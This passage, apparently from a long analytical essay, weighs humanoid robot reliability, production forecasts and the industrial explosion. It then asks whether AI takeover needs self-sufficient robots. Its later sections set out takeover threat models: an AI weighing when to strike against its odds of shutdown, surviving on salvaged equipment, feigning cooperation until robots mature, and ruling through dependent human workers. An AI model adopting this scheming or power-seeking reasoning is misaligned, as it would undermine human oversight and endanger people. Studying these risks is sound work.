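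Lee objects that a robot also has to be repairable, and he does not expect repair to follow such a predictable curve. At Binder's wage, a week of continuous work is worth $5,040, so Lee's robot, whose elbow motor wears out every week, would make money only if each repair cost less than that, including transport and lost time. If the robot worked at a quarter of a person's speed, the limit would be $1,260.

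Repair costs are hard to predict partly because some faults appear only after long use. Understanding AI describes Agility robots that had been in the field for a while before they began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose. When the robot stood up, the cable slid back in and the fault vanished. Agility could fix the design once it understood the problem, but it could not have used a learning curve to predict when such a fault would appear.

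### How many humanoids companies are making

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Agibot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000. Counterpoint projects more than 50,000 shipments for the whole year.

Only 13% of the humanoids went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, or about 4,000 machines between them. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as work in shops. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data.

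Another count, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), gives a similar total, about 19,100, but lists more than 70% as being for "industrial and commercial" use. The two counts almost certainly use different categories. For example, a robot rented out to dance at a shop opening could be classed as either commercial or entertainment. The growth in shipments is therefore much better established than the amount of useful work the robots do.

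#### Extrapolating to 100 million a year

Going from 50,000 robots a year to 100 million is a 2,000-fold increase, which takes about eleven doublings (2^11 = 2,048). The date when output reaches 100 million a year depends on how fast it grows and how long that growth lasts.

| Annual growth from 2026 | Years to 100 million a year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210%, as Counterpoint projects for 2026 | 6.7 | 2033 |
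| 100% | 11 | 2037 |
| 79% | 13 | 2039 |

At the last rate, output would grow from 50,000 in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030, which matches the 2030 forecast in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). The research firm Omdia forecasts more than a million advanced robots a year by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026), which is close to the middle row.

A hundred million humanoids a year would be slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 6 million tonnes, less than a twentieth of the weight of those vehicles, so the amount of material needed is not an obvious obstacle. But with 30 joints each, the robots would need 3 billion compact joint motors a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) therefore considers factory construction and component supply as well as how fast other industries grew.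 It starts from the assumption that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, which would make demand almost unlimited. Without such a leap, a lack of customers might limit production long before a shortage of motors did.

#### Why shipments are a poor measure of labour

A robot adds to the labour supply only if it does more work than people have to do for it:

human labour saved = hours worked × speed relative to a person − hours of human help

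Two robots can each count as one unit shipped and save very different amounts of human work. Suppose that each works 5,000 hours a year. One works at half a person's speed and needs human help for 5% of its hours, so it saves 2,250 hours of human work, a little more than one full-time job. The other works at a quarter of a person's speed and needs help for 20% of its hours, so it saves 250 hours, about an eighth of a job.

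Many current humanoids cannot work 5,000 hours a year. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids in the world, still has to stop several times an hour. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, said that a year or two earlier a G1 could carry a small box for about five minutes before it had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes of rest, so it can work between a third and three-fifths of the time, up from roughly a tenth.

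Fast growth in production also hides how quickly robots wear out. If output doubles every year and has just reached 100 million robots a year, about 144 million will be in service if each lasts ten years, and 72 million if each lasts one. The tenfold difference in durability only halves the number in service, which is equivalent to one year of growth. But if output then levels off at 100 million a year, the number in service will eventually reach a billion if robots last ten years, and only 100 million if they last one. A production boom could therefore make robots look close to replacing people well before they last long enough to do so cheaply.

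### The industrial explosion

These extrapolations assume that people build the robots. If robots built robots, production could speed up further. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages of this process. In the first, AI directs human workers because capable robots are scarce. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, very small machines could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

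Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage from US government data. The calculation works as follows:

1. Input-output tables record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one holds.
2. Binder replaces every industry's workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy has to manufacture like any other product.
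3. A method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest when the economy puts its output back into growth.

The resulting economy would double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because people consume about four-fifths of output and no workers would be available to staff extra factories. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

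The start would be slower, because few robots and automated factories exist. If AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation in Binder's model would double in about four years and again two years later. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. Binder does not predict when such AI will arrive and says it could be 2030 or 2050.

In the model, the growth rate barely changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much per hour of work, so fragile robots would also barely change the growth rate, provided that other robots can repair and replace them.

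How fast the gap will close depends largely on whether robots can do the work at all. Binder argues that hardware is not the bottleneck, because people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have also used them for surgery. This is good evidence that a machine under skilled control can do skilled work. But people maintained those machines and worked around their limits, so the examples do not show that robots could maintain an industry on their own.

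Binder answers several other objections. Mining is only about 1% of output, so scarcer ores would slow growth only a little. Slow adoption would delay an explosion by a few years but not prevent it. Regulation could do more, but a country that banned the robots would fall behind those that allowed them. People freed from other work could do the tasks that nobody can automate. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

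That last answer is reasonable for growth but not for self-sufficiency. An economy 20 times larger than today's would still stop without people if it needed them for one task in 20. The freed workers would also have to be near the remaining tasks, which Lee expects to be widely scattered. The industrial explosion could therefore come years before self-sufficient AI.

### Two precedents

Lee bases much of his forecast on self-driving cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. A year later, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In September 2026, Waymo was operating in 11 cities. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that experts on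 autonomous vehicles had pushed back their forecasts for adoption by an average of one to two years since 2023, and expected large-scale robotaxi services in 2030.

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted in Understanding AI, say learning for robotic manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. If it follows the same path, robots that handle objects will be working commercially in a limited set of places around 2037, with people still advising and maintaining them. Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from lab demonstration to deployed robot in under ten years.

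Forecasts of recent AI progress, by contrast, were mostly too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

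Todd's examples are mostly software, mathematics and company revenue. He also found that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now. So forecasts did worst on what AI could do on a computer and better on the wider economy.

#### Which precedent fits robots?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, for example, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

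Robot tasks vary in how easy they are to check. Software can easily check whether a robot has threaded a nut or crossed a finishing line. A repair is harder to check, because the repaired machine may run at first and then leak a month later. Deciding what to do in a plant where several things are going wrong is even more open-ended. Robots should therefore improve fastest at short, repeated jobs, and more slowly at the varied work of keeping a site running.

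The measurements told earlier can be put on one scale by asking how long the failure rate took to halve.

| What changed | Period | Time for failures to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's humanoid fitting nuts: 9.8% to 2% of attempts failed | 4 months | 1.7 months |
| Language models on XDOF's real-robot tasks: 80.4% to 58.8% failed | 2 months | 4.4 months |
| STRANDS robots: runs lengthened from 28 to 214 hours | 1 year | 4 months |
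| US Air Force drones: 3.83 to 2.91 serious accidents per 100,000 hours | 12 years | 30 years |

The first three rows come from young systems with obvious faults to fix, and each team worked on a fixed set of tasks or buildings. The Air Force had already fixed the easy faults in its drones by 2011, and the change the table shows for them may be partly chance. Robots will probably improve more slowly as they mature, but nobody knows how soon that will happen.

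Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. If that hundredfold reduction in the error rate took the full ten years, the rate halved every 18 months on average.

The choice of improvement rate is enough to explain most of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. Spot needed a significant intervention every 3.25 hours of inspection rounds at the JET reactor. To reach 5,000 hours, the longest time between failures in the earlier fleet calculation, a robot would have to halve its failure rate between ten and eleven times. This would take three and a half years at one halving every four months, or 16 years at one every 18 months. Spot was only inspecting, so a robot that does repairs would start with a shorter time between interventions.

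Robots could become reliable faster than self-driving cars did, because their mistakes are less likely to kill somebody and the AI industry could use them in places closed to the public. Today's robots also have much more capable AI than cars had in 2015. But the hardware could slow them down. Self-driving companies began with a vehicle that a century of engineering had made durable, and needed to add only sensors, computers and software. Humanoid makers are also still improving the hands, joints and cooling.

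Physical testing also limits how fast the gap can close. A program can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in an afternoon, but engineers need long runs or accelerated wear tests to learn how a joint ages, and they have to repeat those tests after a major redesign. A robot introduced in 2033 will have been in use in the field for at most three years when Cotra's ten years are up, so robots might be durable enough by then without anyone knowing it.

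The recent record of AI is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts that robots' intelligence will take a long time to develop. Self-driving is the better guide to progress on durability, repair and handling rare faults, all of which self-sufficiency requires. Cotra's ten-year timeline is possible if the fast early improvements continue into long, unattended work, but no published measurement yet shows this.

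### Surveys and forecasting sites

Surveys do not resolve the disagreement, because most ask about something else.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years, or 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years, or 2050 |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI that outperforms professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
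| 53 Metaculus users | A reliable and general household robot | August 2032 |
| 18 Metaculus users | A robot on sale that can change a baby's nappy unassisted | July 2041 |

The first two estimates come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), as reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The researchers expected it to take 17 years for a robot to wire a house and 27 years for AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, three years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem that its AI agents had found. When Epoch AI reviewed robots early that year, they were still doing simplified versions of connecting the cables in a desktop computer. The researchers misjudged the order as well as the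 speed, so their estimate for house wiring is unreliable and could be too short or too long.

The third row comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

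Binder thinks such a system could also operate robots, but the panel did not forecast that. The panel has also been too cautious about software. Its experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The site Metaculus pools its users' predictions. Its question *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) requires a robot that the public can buy and that changes nappies "reliably and safely". As of October 2025, forecasters on this question expected such a robot nine years later than other forecasters expected a "reliable and general household robot". Part of the gap may come from the different people who answered, but the wording also matters, because a robot could tidy reliably for years before a company was willing to sell it for use on babies.

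None of these questions covers robots that maintain themselves or the industry behind AI. A robot that meets the criteria of the household question in 2032 could still rely on a human repair service and factories staffed by people.

### What both sides would watch

Cotra and Lee largely agree on the evidence that should change their minds over the next two or three years:

- **Hands.** Cotra wants to see robot hands' progress plotted over time. She also asks whether somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is cost, which usually falls with production. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, Lee's longer forecast becomes more plausible.
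- **Cost.** Sticker prices are already low for small humanoids, but according to Understanding AI, a robot's price has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work. The total cost per useful hour would be a better guide.
- **Repairability.** This means how long robots work between repairs, and how much labour and money each repair takes. Public data are scarcest here, although Lee's argument relies on it heavily.
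- **Numbers made.** Lee says that a rapid rise in humanoid production, even of mediocre machines, would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments in 2026 are such a rise, though most of the robots are not doing industrial work.

Lee thinks these indicators can partly make up for one another. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He pays particular attention to humanoids because he expects specialised machines to leave the last 1% of each job to people. Cotra would count both humanoids and specialised machines, as long as machines take over more of the work of producing chips and power.

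Cotra also said she would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. The XDOF results show that it has not. They support her view that the software controlling robots can improve quickly, but the case that the hardware can too still rests mostly on company targets and short trials.

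## Whether AI takeover requires self-sufficient robots

Robots cannot yet run the industry that AI depends on, and some people find this reassuring. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warned that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the crews of the power stations that keep it running.

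The argument from dependence goes like this:

1. AI depends on an industry that people run.
2. Robots cannot yet replace those people.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it would not destroy what it needs.
4. Such an AI would therefore not kill everyone until it could manage without them.

Robots' record so far supports the claim that they cannot yet replace people. AI Impacts adds that better robots would not be enough, because an AI would also need to know it had the skills to use them. It could find out only by practising, and if it skipped the practice, it would be risking its future on untested skills. But people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

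One reader replied that AI Impacts had missed obvious ways to make the problem easier because it hadn't tried to think from the AI's side. Several such ways are possible, and some don't require reliable robots.

### An AI that misjudges its dependence or doesn't care

In a forum discussion of the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), one commenter compared the outcome to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this scenario, an AI plays the part of a villain without thinking through the consequences and ruins civilisation. When it later needs maintenance and tries to call somebody, there is nobody left to help.

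Another commenter objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would be clever enough to foresee this and make itself independent first. The two commenters are describing AIs of different ability. The meltdown scenario requires one that can do enormous harm but is bad at predicting its own needs. Such an AI is plausible, because much of the know-how that keeps a chip plant running is unwritten, and an AI that had learned mainly from documents might not realise how much it was missing.

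An AI might also not value its own survival. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI could do the equivalent. But AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power, and so less reason to kill anyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), however, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes destructive motives that have little to do with power. He suggests that an AI could conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else, or could take a moral idea to a violent extreme. He considers such outcomes a real risk, though not inevitable or even probable.

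Even an AI that wants to survive might act before it is ready. In a forum discussion titled *AI alignment*, one writer pointed out that an AI doesn't need chip plants of its own on the first day. It only has to be confident of getting them later, and it has to weigh that against the risk that people will shut it down or build a rival first. Acting early gives it a better chance of survival than waiting if

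chance of surviving alone now > chance of staying free until ready × chance of surviving alone then

Suppose an AI would have a 20% chance of surviving alone now and a 90% chance once it had better robots. If it has a 50% chance of staying free until then, waiting gives it a 45% chance of surviving, so it should wait. If it has only a 10% chance of staying free, waiting gives it a 9% chance, and acting early looks better. The comparison leaves out peaceful options, such as bargaining with people or accepting a shutdown.

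With today's robots, an AI's chance of surviving without humans is probably close to zero, so an AI that judged its situation correctly would gain almost nothing by killing everyone. As robots improve, that chance will rise, and AI's dependence on humans will gradually protect people less. That protection could become unreliable well before robots are fully self-sufficient.

### Living on salvaged equipment

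Some forum writers think an AI could survive on what people left behind. They imagine a very capable AI running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots, on an Earth where everyone has just died. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI. Solar panels last for 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. The AI would therefore have a long time to rebuild industry.

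The writers also argue that the AI could make chips with simpler equipment than people use. Today's most advanced plants print circuits with extremely complicated machines because these are the cheapest way to make chips in large numbers. A beam of electrons can draw the same circuits with much simpler equipment, but far more slowly. An AI with no customers and plenty of time could make up for the slowness by building huge numbers of these machines.

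Doubters reply that power stations would fail within days or weeks, long before the robots had rebuilt anything. This objection is strong if the AI needs the grid, but not if it has its own solar panels. One doubter conceded that an AI with solar panels could probably rebuild, though very slowly. Many home solar systems shut down during a power cut, so a robot would have to rewire them. A good electrician could do this easily, but even connecting cables inside a computer is still hard for robots.

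The supply of chips seems less of a problem than that of robots. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 chips, people leave behind 10 million usable ones, and half of the remaining chips fail every five years. The supply would last about 50 years. If robots were lost as fast as in the earlier fleet example, where half were gone after 290 days, 50,000 humanoids would fall to about 50 in eight years unless they built replacements.

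Salvage therefore works only if each robot builds more than one successor on average before it breaks down for good:

successors per robot = share of time spent building × working life / hours needed to build one

If a robot works for 10,000 hours, spends half of them building robots and needs 2,500 hours to make each one, it builds two successors. But another doubter suspects each generation would be clumsier and less reliable than the one before. If each generation worked only 90% as long as the last, the number of robots would peak after seven generations, at 14 for every original, and then decline. An AI that learned to build better robots from scrap could avoid this decline.

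No experiment has come close to testing whether salvage could work. The Truss Links assembled themselves only from complete modules that people had made, and a person controlled them. Even some people who think salvage could work consider it riskier for the AI than waiting until the AI is self-sufficient.

### Machines that are not robots

A takeover through biological or molecular technology would avoid the problem of unreliable robots. A bacterium makes all of its own parts from simple chemicals, so it has what NASA's 1980 study called full closure, which no factory has achieved without people. Cotra imagines that AI could eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

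Living things show that small self-copying machines are physically possible, but not that anyone could soon design one to do an AI's work. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He therefore thinks developing such self-copying machines could take decades. Cotra does not rule out much faster progress, and says they disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than any human could discover radically new technology.

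Robots' failure rates can't settle this question. They matter while the new machines are being developed, because an AI without good robots would need people to do the laboratory work. Once the new machines could support the AI by themselves, the reliability of humanoids would no longer matter.

### Waiting for companies to build the robots

An AI that expects to become independent later could cooperate until then. Binder calculates that a cheap humanoid could pay for itself within weeks, so companies have reason to buy capable robots without an AI persuading them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that superintelligent AI would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months. He compares this to wartime, when car factories switched to making weapons.

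People might be pleased to see an AI practising the skills it would need for a takeover, which weakens AI Impacts' point that they would notice. If a chipmaker trains AI to repair its machines, every successful repair saves money and shows the AI that it can do the job. An observer would see the same robots in the same plant whether or not the AI meant to turn on people later.

Waiting is risky for the AI, since people could find out its intentions or replace it with a newer model. It also gives people time to learn how to make AI safe. How much time depends on when robots become self-sufficient, and Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of that differ by decades.

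### Ruling while people keep working

An AI's dependence on humans gives it a reason not to kill everyone, but is little evidence that it wouldn't take control. An AI that needs power-station workers has a reason to keep them alive and make sure they go on working. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly rule the world while relying on people like this. One commenter on the AI Impacts post expected that the cheapest and fastest path to independence would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

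The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory points out in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that rulers have rarely needed to kill most of the people they ruled. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. The example understates what conquest takes, because a German army had already invaded, and soldiers then occupied the country for five years. An AI would need some equivalent of those soldiers, either robots or people who obeyed it.

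Amodei doubts that an AI would need to be physically present, since people already do a lot for others they have never met. An AI might not need force either. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to get rid of humans, because they already work hard to build its data centres, expand its power supply and mine its materials.

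### Karnofsky's case for AI without bodies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known argument that AI could defeat humanity without bodies of its own. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems could do this, not why they would want to. He assumes that each system can do what a skilled person could do from a computer at home, but not that it would be cleverer than people.

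His argument rests on numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing that trained it could then run

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

of AI work, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, so there might soon be billions.

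Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would have no bodies on Earth, but they could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, and about AI for the same reason.

He answers several objections:

- **People could switch the servers off.** Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself.
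- **Rival companies and governments would have AI too.** He thinks this doesn't help if the AI systems cooperate with one another against people.
- **There would be warning signs.** He expects some, but notes that revolutions can go quickly from scattered trouble to open fighting once enough people see a chance of winning.

The argument depends heavily on this cooperation. If copies working for different owners have different goals, 300 million of them are no more united than 300 million people. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI doubted that even one AI would have consistent goals.

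Lee raised a more practical objection in the same discussion. He asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would build an army. A large factory needs permits, and local officials want to meet whoever is in charge. The factory also needs thousands of skilled workers, some of whom would work out what they were making and report it. Lee expects that governments would notice and stop the project long before it became a global threat, though he concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

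Some readers replied that people already take instructions from software all day. Warehouse staff pack the items listed on a screen, and drivers follow the route on a map. Lee said he had trouble seeing how an AI could get from that sort of influence to taking over the world.

Lee's objection works best against an AI that starts with only money and has to build everything in secret. Karnofsky's main scenario starts later, after companies and armies have put AI systems throughout the economy and perhaps in charge of weapons. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they had put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, so he and Karnofsky disagree more about how much control people will give AI than about the danger of doing so.

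In the war in Ukraine, people drive and repair nearly all the ground robots. If each robot lasted 30 days on average, few would be left three months after deliveries stopped. An AI that took over robots like these could perhaps use them in a short conflict, but to hold power with them for years, it would also need the factories and repair crews.

### Why the number of indispensable people matters

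Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that ultimate power now rests with ordinary people, because companies, governments and armies all fail if their members leave. Most soldiers, for example, would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do. Automation would remove this limit for human rulers as well as for AI.

How much power people have over an AI depends partly on how many people it needs. Cotra's rough guess for today is tens of millions. She says the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal for judging the threat, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

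Suppose that one person in 10,000 would help an AI take power, for money, out of conviction or because they expected it to win. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800,000 helpers. If enough of them had the right skills, they could fill a few thousand jobs many times over, but they could not fill tens of millions. To fill that many, the AI would have to persuade or force people who didn't want to help. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than persuading a small, selected group, because the workers are scattered around the world.

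The number of people who could do the work matters too. If an AI needs N workers and P people are able to do the job, it runs short only when

share of people who refuse > 1 − N / P

If a job needs 4,000 workers and only 5,000 people know how to do it, the work suffers once more than 20% refuse. If AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, as Cotra and Lee discuss, and 5 billion adults could then do any of 10 million jobs, more than 99.8% of them would have to refuse before the work suffered. The true share would be lower, because workers have to live near the job or travel to it. But people could still lose most of their leverage while AI needed millions of them, because each worker would be easy to replace.

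People also have leverage over an AI only if they act together. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupation. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and, in retaliation, blocked food transport for weeks, which contributed to a famine. A strike against AI could harm the strikers just as much, because the power stations that supply data centres also supply homes and hospitals. People might not strike if they didn't realise that an AI was in control.

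One reader of Understanding AI suggested protecting this leverage by banning robots that are dexterous enough to maintain computers or other robots. Another thought requiring one person on site for every ten repair robots would be enough. The first replied that inspectors can judge a robot's dexterity more easily than they can detect a hidden internet connection. Either rule would reduce the profit that makes companies want the robots, and would fail if a large country ignored it.

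### Four outcomes compared

AI could end human control in several ways, and they differ greatly in how reliable robots have to be.

| Outcome | Robot reliability needed | Does present evidence bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and AI survives | Very high, unless AI has another technology | Yes, strongly for robots but hardly at all for biological machines |
| Everyone dies and AI fails too | None afterwards | Only on whether AI would fail, not on whether it would try |
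| AI keeps lasting control over living people | Low, if people do the repairs | Partly, through the number of people AI needs |
| People gradually lose control | None at first | Little at first, more as robots replace workers |

If everyone died, AI could survive only if robots kept the power supply and computers running from the first day and could replace both before they wore out. No robot in the failure logs, factory trials or laboratory tests comes close to doing this. With a stock of salvaged equipment, less capable robots could be enough at first, but they would still have to build their successors.

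Causing human extinction would be difficult even without that requirement. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied whether AI could do it, and he summarised their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They found it would be very hard, though not impossible, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. The team thought it would need four things: the ability to carry on without people, the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.

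Dependence on the grid also makes it less likely that AI and humanity would both die out, because the AI might stop working within days, before it had killed everyone. It could still kill a very large number of people without any improvement in robots. Strictly speaking, this would not be a takeover, because the AI would not gain lasting control.

The Existential Risk Observatory criticises RAND for considering only direct attempts to kill everyone. An AI with secure control could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including becoming self-sufficient. Control over living people could therefore be a stage on the way to extinction. During that stage, the AI could manage with the robots of 2026, as long as enough people kept repairing them.

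People could also lose control without any conflict. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who worked on this idea, called "gradual disempowerment", contrasts it with a sudden takeover by a rogue AI. For example, a company might let AI make more and more of its decisions because its competitors do, until nobody understands the business well enough to overrule it. Losing control this way wouldn't require robots, because managers and officials work mostly at desks.

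An AI takeover would be harder to reverse if robots did the essential physical work. As long as people drove the lorries and repaired the power stations, they could refuse to carry out an AI's decisions. If robots had been doing those jobs for twenty years, a government that wanted to switch the AI off would first have to train people to do them again.
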